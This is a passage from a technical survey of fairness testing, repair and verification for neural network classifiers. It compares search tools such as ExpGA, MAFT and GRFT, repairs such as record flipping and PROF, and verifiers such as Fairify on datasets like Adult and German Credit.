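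The number of generated instances therefore doesn't show how many people a network treats unfairly. A more direct test changes the protected attribute in real records and nothing else, as Zhang and colleagues did with the unaltered comments. The original record in each pair then describes a real person, though the altered copy may still be contradictory. Xiao and colleagues used both this measure and the usual one, the share of random inputs that are discriminatory. Retraining on LIMI's instances reduced discrimination by 46 percent on random inputs but by only 33 percent on real records.

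Restricting tests to natural records also has a drawback. Naturalness here means resemblance to the existing data, so the restriction can leave out people who are rare in the data, for whom the network had the fewest examples to learn from. For example, a man who works as a household servant is unusual in Adult, and a generator trained on the same records may seldom produce one, even though such a man could apply for a loan. Du and Chen raise a similar concern about rules that exclude combinations involving a protected attribute. A rule that no one can be both very young and a university graduate would exclude the exceptionally talented students who do graduate very young, and a model could treat them unfairly because of their age.

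## Search methods that do without the model's gradient, 2022–2025

Like LIMI, three other tools from 2022 to 2025, ExpGA, MAFT and GRFT, need only a classifier's outputs. This makes them usable when a company buys a scoring system and can't see its weights, or when a model has no useful gradient. A random forest, for example, combines many decision trees, so its output changes in jumps and is flat in between. The three tools also help show how much of the success of ADF and its successors came from the gradient.

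### ExpGA: seeds chosen by explanation

*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* introduced ExpGA in May 2022. Its designers assume that if gender ranks high among the features that explain a prediction, changing gender may well change the prediction. ExpGA runs LIME on the training records to rank each record's features by importance, and keeps a record as a seed if the protected attribute ranks high enough. The cut-off is generous, since a record from Adult can qualify even if gender ranks only around seventh out of 13 features. The designers chose this threshold so that about a fifth of the records would qualify.

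The seeds form the first population of a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. For each candidate x, ExpGA creates two versions with opposite protected values, x′ and x″, and computes

fitness(x) = |P(x′) − P(x″)|

where P is the predicted probability of one class. Each generation then goes through four steps:

1. **Selection.** ExpGA draws candidates in proportion to their fitness, so it picks one with a fitness of 0.3 three times as often as one with 0.1.
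2. **Crossover.** Pairs of candidates swap a run of neighbouring features.
3. **Mutation.** Each non-protected value has a 5 percent chance of changing.
4. **Checking.** ExpGA saves every candidate whose two versions receive different decisions.

The formula indirectly favours candidates near the decision boundary, because the same gap in raw scores makes a larger difference in probability there. Selection therefore moves the population towards the boundary, as ADF's gradient steps do. Crossover can move a candidate much further than a one-unit step, but it can just as easily combine one person's age with another's incompatible marital status.

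ExpGA found 141,049 discriminatory instances in an hour on a five-layer network trained on the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute. In the same test, ADF found 24,974, Aequitas 1,797 and Symbolic Generation 871. Across six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, ExpGA found 1.4 to 8.1 times as many as ADF. On a random forest, where ADF can't run, ExpGA found 156,259 instances for gender on Adult, while Aequitas found 1,210.

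ExpGA's genetic algorithm matters more than its seeds. When random exploration replaced the algorithm but the seeds were kept, the success rate never exceeded 6 percent, compared with an average of about 49 percent for the full tool. ExpGA does much worse on text, because a word has few suitable replacements. On film reviews, with gender as the protected attribute, only 5.6 percent of the texts it generated were discriminatory.

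### MAFT: estimating the gradient from outputs

*MAFT* keeps EIDIG's algorithm but estimates the gradient instead of computing it by backpropagation. It changes one feature at a time and measures how the output responds:

g̃ᵢ = (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

Here f is the predicted probability, h is the size of the change, and eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For the function x² at x = 2, the true slope is 4. The formula gives 4.001 with h = 0.001 and 5 with h = 1.

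For n features, each gradient estimate takes n + 1 queries, one for the original input and one for each altered copy. A step in the global phase needs gradients for both x and x′, so it takes 2(n + 1) queries, plus those that check for discrimination. Without the checks, that is 26 queries for a version of Adult with 12 features and 276 for the medical survey data with 137. MAFT saves a great deal of time by sending the altered copies to the model as one batch, but a provider that charges per record would still charge for every copy.

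The designers tried values of h from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10. Very small values gave poor results because the changes in output were too small for the computer's arithmetic. Results were stable above 10⁻⁵, and the designers recommend h = 1. This value suits coded attributes, which can change only by whole units. With h = 1, the formula measures the effect of a one-unit increase, which the true gradient only predicts. But it doesn't measure decreases, and for a feature already at its maximum it uses a value outside the permitted range.

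Across 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, MAFT found 5.6 percent more discriminatory instances than EIDIG and ran 16 percent slower, but neither difference was statistically significant. On most datasets, the average cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients was above 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Access to the weights therefore gave EIDIG hardly any advantage on these small networks. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari list MAFT among the white-box tools, from which it was developed, although it does not need access to the model's weights.

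MAFT needs probabilities. For a model that returns only decisions, its designers suggest replacing the probabilities with zeros and ones. Every gradient estimate would then be zero unless a single step flipped the decision. The fitness scores of the genetic tools would give just as little guidance.

### GRFT and the value of more starting points

Quan, Li and colleagues asked in *Dissecting Global Search* (2025) whether the global or the local phase limits the existing tools. They gave ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair 100,000 local trials each, divided among different numbers of starting instances.

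| Starting instances × trials around each | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1,000 | 17,694 | 15,438 | 13,232 |
| 200 × 500 | 21,623 | 19,332 | 16,223 |
| 400 × 250 | 25,341 | 23,058 | 19,296 |
| 500 × 200 | 27,525 | 24,834 | 20,984 |

Using 500 starting instances instead of 100 raised the number of discriminatory instances by 56 to 61 percent. ADF found an average of 55 discriminatory instances around each start in 200 trials and 177 in 1,000. If the starts were equally good, 28 percent of the first 200 trials succeeded, but only 15 percent of the next 800 did. A local phase that keeps changing the same few features and runs into inputs it has already tried would be expected to show this decline.

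Quan and colleagues did not count the work of finding the extra starts, which they consider minimal. In its original experiments, ADF turned about a third of its Adult seeds into starting instances for gender. At that rate, finding 400 more would take about 1,200 seeds and at most 12,000 rounds of global search. Counting this work would reduce the benefit somewhat but not cancel it.

The tools' order reverses the published ranking, in which NeuronFair came first and ADF last. The main difference is that all the tools now had the same number of starting instances, while most of NeuronFair's earlier lead came from finding more starting instances. When Zheng and colleagues compared the local phases alone, they also counted 1,000 distinct inputs around each start, regardless of how many attempts those inputs took.

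Quan and colleagues fixed the number of attempts instead, so a repeated input or a step that changes nothing uses up an attempt. This probably lowers NeuronFair's results most, because its softmax rule concentrates on very few features and some of its steps change none. EIDIG may have come slightly behind ADF because it reuses old gradients. The networks may also have affected the results, since Quan and colleagues trained their own.

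Their tool, GRFT (Genetic-Random Fairness Testing), puts most of its effort into the global phase. From each seed, it makes 100 candidates by randomly moving non-protected features up or down by as much as five units. It scores them by

fitness(x) = Σₖ ‖f(x) − f(xₖ)‖₁

where the xₖ are versions of x with other protected values, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences in the class probabilities. If no candidate is discriminatory, GRFT breeds a new generation from the highest-scoring tenth, for up to ten generations. As soon as a generation contains discriminatory instances, GRFT keeps them all and goes on to the next seed.

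The local phase is a random search. GRFT moves one randomly chosen non-protected feature by one unit and goes back a step if the result isn't discriminatory.

On Adult, GRFT's global phase produced 5,072 starting instances from 1,000 seeds, against 526 for EIDIG and 429 for ADF, which both stop at one per seed. GRFT's genetic algorithm may have contributed little to this. Random sampling on earlier Adult networks found that roughly 3 percent of instances were discriminatory for gender. If the same share holds among the candidates around a seed, there is a 95 percent chance that the first 100 random candidates include at least one discriminatory instance, in which case GRFT stops before breeding any. A control with random candidates and no breeding would show how much the genetic algorithm adds.

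Quan and colleagues did swap phases between tools, using 1,000 seeds from Adult and 100 local trials around each start.

| Global phase | Local phase | Discriminatory instances | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRFT | GRFT (random) | 13,079 | 1.8 |
| GRFT | EIDIG | 23,039 | 705.8 |
| GRFT | NeuronFair | 19,738 | 2,496.9 |
| EIDIG | GRFT (random) | 2,340 | 22.4 |
| NeuronFair | GRFT (random) | 1,944 | 28.6 |

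Gradients still help the local search. After GRFT's global phase, EIDIG's gradient-based local phase found 76 percent more discriminatory instances than random steps did, but the search took almost 400 times as long.

Much of that time difference probably comes from how the tools were programmed. GRFT processes all its seeds in batches, which Quan and colleagues argue gradient-based tools can't easily do. But one backward pass can compute the input gradients for a whole batch, much as training does for the weights. A batched version of EIDIG should be much faster, so the comparison overstates how much time computing gradients takes.

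### Searching models that are already fairer

Quan and colleagues also tested repaired models. One repair, Faire, adds layers that dampen neurons linked to protected attributes. Another retrains the network on extra copies of its training records, with the protected attribute flipped and the label unchanged. The table lists the average number of discriminatory instances over five datasets.

| Model | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | GRFT |
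|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 146,628 | 150,672 | 138,732 | 305,820 |
| Repaired by Faire | 90,542 | 90,517 | 82,228 | 278,344 |
| Retrained on discriminatory instances | 46,161 | 35,179 | 23,984 | 147,134 |
| Retrained on flipped records | 979 | 840 | 2,011 | 7,217 |

On the models repaired by Faire, GRFT found 3.07 times as many instances as EIDIG and took 84 seconds, compared with EIDIG's 8,728. Its lead grew as the models became fairer, from twice as many instances on the unrepaired models to almost nine times as many on those retrained on flipped records.

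GRFT leads far more consistently in speed than in the number of instances it finds. The paper states that GRFT found the most instances for every dataset and attribute combination, but the paper's results include exceptions. On the unrepaired network for Bank Marketing, GRFT found 138,389 and EIDIG found 257,761. All three gradient tools also found more instances than GRFT on Adult when age and race were both protected.

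Quan and colleagues suggest that fairer models have smoother gradients, which guide the search less well. They didn't test this, and smoother gradients are normally easier to follow.

A more likely reason is that the two scores in a pair are closer together. If a repair shrinks the gap between them to a tenth of its size, an ADF step that reaches the boundary is only about a tenth as likely to leave the scores on opposite sides. The gradient still points towards the boundary, but the search steps over the narrow region where the scores fall on opposite sides. As the model relies less on gender, the gradients at x and x′ also become more alike, so more features agree in sign and the steps get longer.

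GRFT scatters 100 candidates around each seed, so it has more chances to land inside a narrow band. On the Adult networks retrained on flipped records, GRFT found 1,439 starting instances from 1,000 seeds, while ADF found 71 and EIDIG found 66.

DICE also collects several starting points per seed, but not all of them are discriminatory. *Performance of GRFT across Vanilla and Repaired Models*, a supplement to the GRFT paper, reports that DICE found more discriminatory instances than ADF and EIDIG on Adult and Bank Marketing but fewer on COMPAS and LSAC.

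GRFT's fitness score can also serve as a penalty in training:

L = L_cls + λ · Σₓ fitness(x)

L_cls is the ordinary classification loss, the sum runs over the training records, and Quan and colleagues set λ to 1. The penalty applies even when both versions of a person receive the same decision, so it narrows the band. It also requires no generated instances. GRFT found an average of 2,851 instances in models trained this way, 60.5 percent fewer than after retraining on flipped records. Average accuracy was 79.8 percent, compared with 80.4 percent for the unrepaired models.

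The loss reduces the same quantity that GRFT uses to guide its search, so a lower count could partly reflect weaker guidance for the search. The share of discriminatory inputs in a random sample would be a better test of the repair.

### Comparing counts between papers

Six research groups have run ADF on Adult with gender as the protected attribute, and their counts differ by a factor of more than four.

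| Experiment | Search limit | Instances found by ADF |
|---|---|---|
| ADF's original experiments | 1,000 seeds, 1,000 trials per start | 47,644 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 seeds, 1,000 trials per start | 33,365 |
| Quan and colleagues | 1,000 seeds, 1,000 trials per start | 50,331 |
| *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* | one hour | 24,974 |
| Monjezi and colleagues | 15 minutes | 18,200 |
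| Xiao and colleagues | one hour | 11,540 |

Different time limits explain some of this variation, but the counts also vary under the same limit. The networks with counts of 47,644 and 33,365 had almost the same accuracy and similar shares of discriminatory inputs in random samples. But ADF found 28 percent more starting instances in the first network and 12 percent more instances around each, which together made the first count 43 percent higher.

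Results for other tools vary even more. ExpGA, which had found 141,049 instances in an hour, found 2,831 in the experiments by Quan and colleagues, where its runs on unrepaired models took about six hours on average. NeuronFair found 3.7 times as many instances as ADF in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, but fewer than half as many as ADF in those by Quan and colleagues. The seeds and the time limit cannot easily explain such reversals, so much of the difference must come from the networks and the reimplemented tools.

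Du and Chen (2024), in *Contexts Matter*, tested how much the performance of fairness testing tools depends on the network being tested. They trained networks on 12 datasets while varying the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and number of layers), the selection of records, and the bias in the labels. They ran Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG on the trained networks. Poorly tuned hyperparameters generally made the tools less successful, and biased data made them more successful. Either could change which tool ranked first, so a ranking from one set of networks may not hold for another.

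The number of discriminatory instances a tool finds is also a poor measure of how common discrimination is, because it mostly depends on when the search stopped. Du and Chen put the number of possible records for Adult at 4.81 billion. If 3.14 percent of them are discriminatory, there are about 150 million, and ADF's 47,644 are about one in 3,000 of those. A larger census dataset in the same study has 4.13 × 10¹⁵ possible records. The tools also find largely different instances. In one comparison on Adult, 72,729 of GRFT's instances were new, and only 259 overlapped with those of ADF, EIDIG or NeuronFair.

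Counts are more useful for comparing tools on the same network with the same limits, or for comparing a network before and after a change. Even then, the result can depend on the tool. Retraining on flipped records removed 99.4 percent of the discriminatory instances when measured with EIDIG but 97.6 percent when measured with GRFT, so the share remaining was four times as large with GRFT. Random sampling, as in Themis, avoids this problem.

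### What access to the internals still offers

For small tables, a tester who wants many discriminatory instances no longer needs the gradient. The gradient becomes more useful as the number of features grows. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so MAFT would need 12,289 queries for an estimate that backpropagation gives in one backward pass. Limited queries also justify the extra computation of guided steps, since EIDIG's local phase found more instances than random steps did in the same number of trials.

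Searching for discriminatory images doesn't always require gradients. GRFT changes only 10 to 50 random pixel values at a time. On a network that detects smiles, it found 543 discriminatory instances, while NeuronFair found 87. But GRFT used the same adversarial perturbation as NeuronFair to simulate a change of gender, so it is doubtful that these instances show gender discrimination.

Some other tasks require the network's weights. A black-box search can't identify the neurons that carry information about gender, and a developer needs the weights to change individual neurons. A search that finds no discriminatory instances doesn't prove that none exist, and a solver such as HyFair's needs the weights to attempt that proof.

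## Repairing the model and proving the repair, up to 2026

The search tools collect thousands of discriminatory instances mainly so that a developer can retrain the model on them. Udeshi and colleagues already built automatic retraining into Aequitas. A generated person has no real income or credit history to serve as a label, so the new records must be labelled some other way. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) describes the usual procedure for ADF and EIDIG, which is to draw 5 percent of the generated instances at random, label them by majority vote, add them to the original training data and train the model again.

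Zhang and colleagues report that retraining with ADF's instances reduced discrimination by 57.2 percent on average. The Zhang and colleagues who built EIDIG report 80.03 percent for their method, and Zheng and colleagues report 87.24 percent for NeuronFair. These figures are not directly comparable because the experiments used different networks. When Zheng and colleagues retrained their own networks on ADF's instances, discrimination fell by 83.30 percent, which narrows the gap between ADF and NeuronFair from about 30 percentage points to about 4.

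### Does finding more instances help?

Zheng and colleagues also retrained on instances from Aequitas, which found far fewer than NeuronFair. They used 10 percent of the instances each tool had found. The last three columns of the table list the share of random inputs that are discriminatory instances.

| Dataset and protected attribute | NeuronFair's instances per Aequitas instance | Original | Retrained, Aequitas | Retrained, NeuronFair |
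|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 61 | 2.88% | 0.45% | 0.19% |
| Adult, race | 13 | 8.91% | 0.61% | 0.57% |
| Adult, age | 15 | 14.56% | 4.40% | 3.30% |
| German Credit, gender | 16 | 5.16% | 0.76% | 0.49% |
| German Credit, age | 6 | 30.90% | 3.66% | 2.32% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 30 | 1.38% | 0.68% | 0.39% |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 2.03% | 1.48% | 0.52% |
| MEPS, gender | 21 | 5.10% | 1.30% | 1.26% |

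Aequitas's instances reduced discrimination by 81.18 percent, six points less than NeuronFair's. These averages come from the column totals, and German Credit with age makes up almost half of the original total. Giving the eight reductions equal weight produces averages of 71.6 percent for Aequitas and 83.6 percent for NeuronFair. This wider gap comes largely from COMPAS, where Aequitas contributed only about 66 records.

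Beyond some minimum, extra instances add little. On Adult with gender, about 200 records from Aequitas removed 84 percent of the discrimination, and about 12,200 from NeuronFair removed 93 percent. On Bank Marketing, ADF found over 16 times as many instances as Aequitas, yet the network retrained on them ended up slightly worse than the one retrained on Aequitas's, at 0.76 percent. NeuronFair led in every row. Zheng and colleagues credit the diversity of its instances, but they would have needed equally large samples from each tool to separate the effect of diversity from that of number.

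It is also odd that 200 records in a training set of about 34,000 had such a large effect. In ADF's original experiments, about 2,400 added records reduced gender discrimination on the Adult dataset by only 47 percent. Differences in how the two groups trained their networks probably explain more of this gap than the records do. Neither group reports a control in which the network trains for equally long without added records, so part of the improvement may come from the extra training itself.

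Random inputs are meaningless for text, so Zhang and colleagues generated a separate set of discriminatory comments and measured how many were no longer discriminatory after retraining. The average was 60.2 percent. Certified training did about as well, at 61.0 percent, and doesn't require a search for discriminatory instances. It computes a limit on how far any permitted word substitution can move the output and trains the network to keep that limit small.

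### Flipped records, Faire and NeuFair

An even simpler repair for tabular data is to add a copy of each record with the protected attribute flipped, then retrain. If gender has two values, each man in the enlarged data has a female counterpart with the same label, so gender gives no information about the label once the other features are known. Some copies are contradictory, such as female husbands, but here they help because the network learns to treat them like any other record.

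Quan and colleagues compared this with six other repairs, using GRFT to count the remaining discriminatory instances. RULER, one of the six, trains in two phases with an adversarial search for unfair inputs. Multitask learning adds a second output that predicts the protected attribute and trains the shared layers to make that prediction fail.

| Model | Discriminatory instances, average | Accuracy |
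|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 305,820 | 80.4% |
| Multitask learning | 575,645 | 74.8% |
| Faire | 278,344 | 77.5% |
| CARE | 196,784 | 79.5% |
| RULER | 196,444 | 79.0% |
| Retrained on EIDIG's instances | 147,134 | 79.9% |
| Retrained on flipped records | 7,217 | 79.1% |
| Trained with GRFT's loss | 2,851 | 79.8% |

Flipping left about a twentieth as many discriminatory instances as retraining on generated instances did. The two most successful repairs both use pairs made from the whole training set, and neither looks for biased neurons or needs a search tool. The figure for multitask learning covers only three of the five datasets because, on German Credit and COMPAS, multitask learning produced networks that gave every input the same output, so the tools found no discriminatory instances in them.

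Faire and CARE both look for the neurons responsible for biased decisions. Faire targets individual discrimination. As Quan and colleagues describe it, Faire sorts neurons into those linked to protected attributes and those linked to other features, then adds a "condition layer" after each hidden layer to weaken the first group and strengthen the second. Training adjusts only these new layers, not the original weights.

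NeuFair targets group fairness, so counting discriminatory instances would not measure its success. It repairs a trained network using dropout, which is normally a training technique. Simulated annealing searches for a set of neurons to switch off that narrows the gap between groups while keeping the predictions useful. According to Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, the search comes with statistical guarantees, which cover only group outcomes.

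Quantizing a repaired network, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on small devices, can undo part of the repair. When Quan and colleagues quantized the German Credit network retrained on flipped records, with age protected, the number of instances GRFT found rose from 16,572 to between 62,142 and 70,433. The count hardly changed for the Adult network with age protected.

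### How a verifier proves fairness

Verification tries to prove that a network has no discriminatory instances, which none of these tests can do. *DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses two copies of the network, as HyFair does, and joins them so that they share every feature except the protected ones. The network is free of individual discrimination exactly when the two copies agree on every possible input, and existing solvers for neural networks can try to prove that they do.

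Proving fairness for a whole network is usually too hard, so Fairify, published in 2023, splits the input domain into smaller regions, for example by age bracket, and checks each one separately. Within a small region, some ReLU neurons output zero for every permitted input, so the verifier can delete them and pass a smaller network to the solver. For each region, the solver proves fairness, returns a discriminatory pair or runs out of time.

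FairQuant replaces the solver's exact reasoning with bounds on the network's output. Suppose that in some region every man's score lies between 0.2 and 1.1 and every woman's between 0.1 and 0.9. With a threshold of zero, the network approves them all, so the region is fair. If the women's scores lie between −0.9 and −0.1 instead, changing gender flips every decision in the region. FairQuant halves the region and tries again only if either range contains zero, because the bounds are then too loose to classify it.

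The result gives the shares of the input domain that are certainly fair, certainly unfair and undecided. Xie and colleagues compute a similar score. If changing race never affects the decision for 800 of 1,000 possible inputs, the score is 80 percent. Stopping the computation early gives a lower bound on the score. Like the share estimated by Themis, this score counts every possible input equally, however unlikely such a person is.

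Huang and colleagues compared Fairify with their own tools, PyCT and PyFair, on 25 networks. PyCT runs a network on one input, records the condition behind each ReLU unit, and then uses a solver to look for protected values that would reverse a condition. PyFair does the same on two joined copies of the network. Fairify found a discriminatory pair in 19 networks and PyCT in 23, but Fairify had a limit of 1,800 seconds, while some of PyCT's runs took many hours. PyCT found five cases that Fairify missed, three of them in less than 1,800 seconds, and missed one that Fairify found.

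Both tools found discriminatory pairs in four Bank Marketing networks where random sampling had found none. One of these was BM4, which HyFair's solver had certified as free of violations. Both tools also found pairs in BM7, the other network HyFair had certified, where 1.42 percent of randomly sampled records were discriminatory. HyFair's tolerance of 0.05 could allow a small change in output that crosses the decision threshold, but the new results add to the doubts about its certificates.

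PyFair also found a discriminatory pair in each of three networks retrained on instances from ADF or EIDIG, after searches of four to seven hours. A hundred random records would probably have been enough to find one, because between 1.00 and 2.61 percent of sampled records were still discriminatory in those networks.

Proving the absence of discrimination was much harder. Huang and colleagues made five German Credit networks fair by zeroing all the weights leading from the age input, so age could not affect the output. A person could see this at once from the weights, but PyFair proved it for only two of the five networks within 1,800 seconds, and one of those proofs took 1,798 seconds.

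### PROF: bounding the outputs and changing the last layer

Ma and colleagues' tool, PROF, uses bounds to repair the network as well as to check it. It starts with a repair set of 100 training records. For each record x, it uses the set S(x) of all people who count as similar to x, for example those who differ only in race. The repair is meant to make the network give everyone in S(x) the same decision.

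PROF's first step works on all layers except the last. It computes lower and upper bounds for each activation in the last hidden layer that hold for everyone in S(x). It then trains the network for 200 steps to narrow these intervals, with a second loss that preserves accuracy on up to 500 further training records. The bounds cover all of a person's counterparts together, including any that fall between the particular ones sampled by earlier methods.

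Narrower intervals make discrimination less likely but don't rule it out, so the second step changes the last layer by solving

minimise ‖ΔW‖₁ + |Δb|

subject, for each record in the repair set, to every possible score being at least zero or every possible score being below zero. ΔW and Δb are the changes to the last layer's weights and constant, and ‖·‖₁ adds up their absolute sizes. For each record, a variable that can be 0 or 1 selects which of the two decisions everyone in S(x) will get. There are 100 such variables regardless of the size of the network, which keeps the problem manageable.

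Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a two-input network. The protected attribute x₁ ranges from 0 to 8. The other input, x₂, is 0 for the person in question, and people with x₂ from −1 to 1 count as similar.

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 6x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6x₂)

y = 1 − 0.1·h₁ − 0.1·h₂

The network predicts the positive class if y is at least zero. For x = (4, 0), both activations are 4, so y = 0.2. For the similar person (8, 1), the activations are 14 and 2, so y = −0.6. The two predictions differ, so the first person is a discriminatory instance.

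The simplest bounds treat each neuron separately. Both x₁ + 6x₂ and x₁ − 6x₂ lie between −6 and 14, so each activation lies between 0 and 14. In the worst case, both activations are 14 and y is −1.8. To keep y from going below zero in that case, the solver would have to change each weight from −0.1 to −1/28, or about −0.036.

But this worst case can't happen, because h₁ = 14 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 14 requires x₂ = −1. PROF therefore keeps track of how the activations depend on the inputs. A straight line above the ReLU function gives

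h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2

h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2

Adding the two lines cancels x₂ and leaves h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.4x₁ + 8.4, which is at most 19.6. This bound permits larger weights, so the repair can be smaller.

| Bounds | Largest h₁ + h₂ | Repaired weights | Total change in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 28 | −0.036 | 0.129 |
| Linear bounds (PROF) | 19.6 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| Exact range | 16 | −0.0625 | 0.075 |

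With PROF's weights, the scores of the two people become 0.59 and 0.18, so both get the positive decision. The proof holds because the linear bounds contain every score that can occur, along with some that can't.

The constraints multiply unknown weights by unknown activations, which the solver can't handle directly. PROF avoids this by using the duality theorem of linear programming. The solver instead searches for multipliers that make the known inequalities add up to the required bound, as the two lines above added up to 19.6, which removes the activations from the problem.

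The second step doesn't use the person's correct label and picks whichever consistent decision requires the smaller total change, even if that decision is wrong. Only the first step explicitly protects accuracy.

### PROF against three other repairs

Ma and colleagues repaired networks from the Fairify and FairQuant experiments, comparing PROF with flipping, CARE and GRFT's loss on nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The first three rows of the table show the average share of records that were discriminatory instances.

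| | Original | Flipping | CARE | GRFT's loss | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair set (100 records) | 9.22% | 3.56% | 3.33% | 2.78% | 0% |
| Full dataset | 10.56% | 4.13% | 4.54% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
| Random inputs | 4.79% | 1.90% | 3.49% | 1.31% | 0.33% |
| Accuracy lost, percentage points | – | 1.81 | 2.37 | 3.32 | 2.27 |
| Seconds | – | about 1 | 244 | about 1 | 18 |

Overall, PROF left by far the fewest discriminatory instances, with a moderate loss of accuracy. On COMPAS with age, accuracy fell from 73.85 percent to 70.28 percent with PROF, 65.43 percent with CARE and 63.24 percent with GRFT's loss. On Adult with race, however, 1.48 percent of the dataset remained discriminatory after PROF, compared with 0.64 percent after training with GRFT's loss.

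CARE is the only method here that locates neurons, and on average it did no better than flipping. The average for the full dataset depends heavily on COMPAS with age, where CARE left 16.96 percent and flipping left 4.83 percent. CARE did better than flipping in five of the nine cases on the full dataset but in only three on random inputs, so locating neurons gave no consistent advantage. CARE also took over 200 times as long as flipping.

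Flipping removed nearly all the discriminatory instances in the experiments by Quan and colleagues but did much worse in those by Ma and colleagues. There, on the Adult dataset with race as the protected attribute, the discriminatory share of the dataset rose from 4.15 to 5.56 percent. Quan and colleagues retrained on a flipped copy of the whole training set, while Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the finished network for about a second, which is too short to use much data. Their comparison is fair for developers who have only a few hundred records, but it is weak evidence about how well flipping works when all the training data are available.

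Ma and colleagues then ran ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and GRFT on the networks before and after repair, this time including pairs of protected attributes. After repair with PROF, the tools found on average 84 to 95 percent fewer discriminatory instances. With the other three repairs, the tools found more instances after repair than before in 32 of 192 comparisons. The highest ratio of instances after repair to instances before was 5.79, for NeuronFair on the German Credit network repaired by flipping, with gender as the protected attribute.

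Results from another of Ma and colleagues' German Credit networks suggest one more reason to prefer random sampling to the search tools, although they conclude that the tools reveal defects better. After training with GRFT's loss, with gender protected, the discriminatory share of random inputs fell from 7.43 to 1.98 percent. ADF found 1.20 times as many discriminatory instances as before, EIDIG 1.01 times, GRFT 0.63 times and NeuronFair 0.05 times. The tools' counts disagree about whether the network improved because the searches react differently to a changed network.

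### How far the guarantee reaches

PROF's proof covers the people in S(x) for each of the 100 records in the repair set. Few of these records were discriminatory before the repair (three on Adult with gender, one on Bank Marketing). If the protected attribute is gender, a developer can also check all 100 quickly by switching each record's gender. GRFT's loss offers no guarantee, but it left no discriminatory records in the repair set in five of the nine cases.

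Ma and colleagues measured how well the repair carries over to everyone else, which is the more useful result, but they did not prove it. After PROF repaired the Adult model for race and age together, 2.71 percent of the dataset was still discriminatory. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Huang and colleagues point out that such a result doesn't automatically cover the rounding in a real program, and quantization changes the numbers much more than rounding does.

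Under the narrow definition, a developer can guarantee fairness for the whole input domain by setting gender to the same value in every record before the network receives it, as Huang and colleagues in effect did with age. The decision then can't depend on the gender column, and no solver is needed. Like a network repaired by PROF, this network could still favour husbands over wives. Ma and colleagues don't include this repair in their comparison, so it is unknown how much more accuracy, if any, PROF preserves.

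The case for PROF is clearer when similar people may also differ slightly in other features. In one test on Adult, people count as similar if their weekly hours differ by at most one, whatever their race. Holding the protected attribute constant doesn't guarantee that they get the same decision. Over six such tests, PROF reduced the discriminatory share of the dataset from 6.68 to 0.52 percent, while flipping reduced it only to 4.53 percent.

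Under this definition, though, zero violations is the wrong target for the whole domain. If 40 and 41 working hours must always lead to the same decision, and so must 41 and 42, then by the same reasoning every number of hours must, and the network cannot use working hours at all. Any network that does use them must give different decisions to some pairs of similar people.

### What the German Credit networks had learned

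The German Credit network that Ma and colleagues repaired was 72.67 percent accurate on 300 test records, and Quan and colleagues report 76.2 percent. But the networks in the experiments on ADF, NeuronFair and DICE reached 100 percent. Zheng and colleagues call their figures "training results", so they probably measured accuracy on records the network had already seen. For applicants a network hasn't seen, 72 to 76 percent is a realistic level.

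A network that has memorised 600 people can have a decision boundary that winds around individual records, so that a change of age crosses it in many places. The shares of random inputs that were discriminatory partly fit this explanation. With age as the protected attribute, the share was 27.93 percent in ADF's network and 30.90 percent in NeuronFair's, but 8.77 percent in the network from Ma and colleagues. With gender, the shares were 7.68, 5.16 and 7.43 percent respectively. Memorisation alone therefore doesn't explain the results, and the groups may have coded age differently.

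The earlier German Credit experiments still show how quickly a search finds discriminatory instances in those networks. They are weak evidence about credit models anyone would use, or about how much retraining would help such a model. This is less of a problem for Adult, where the networks reached 84 to 89 percent accuracy in all these experiments.

The low accuracy raises another doubt about PROF's results, because the repaired networks may approve nearly everyone. Seven in ten people in German Credit have good credit, so a program that approves everyone is right about 70 percent of the time. The networks repaired for gender and for age were both 69.67 percent accurate, and neither the random samples nor any of the four search tools found a discriminatory instance in them. Networks that approve nearly everyone would produce both results. Ma and colleagues don't report how many applicants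 the repaired networks reject, which would show whether this happened.

### Consistent decisions learned from biased labels

Even a proof of consistency applies only to the finished network. Suppose past loan officers rejected women with short employment histories but approved similar men, and the network learned to reject everyone with a short history. Changing an applicant's gender wouldn't change the network's decision, but some decisions would still depend on the officers' bias.

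*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) looks for a few training labels that, if reversed before training, would change the network's prediction for a given person. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten labels out of 10,000, so trying every combination is impractical. The method ranks training records by their influence in a linear regression and by how many hidden neurons are in the same on or off state for the record as for the person. It then reverses labels in that order, retraining the network each time, until the prediction changes or it reaches a set limit.

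A tester can restrict the search to people whose prediction stays the same when the protected attribute changes, since PROF and the verifiers would pass these cases. A changed prediction shows that the decision depended on those labels, but not that the labels were biased. Someone has to judge that from knowledge of how the lender or employer made its past decisions.

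## Locating bias neurons in language models, 2024–2026

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each of the tens of thousands of words that could come next, so a researcher has to choose which of those words count as the decision. A protected attribute like gender appears as a word in the prompt, such as "woman" or a first name, rather than in its own column.

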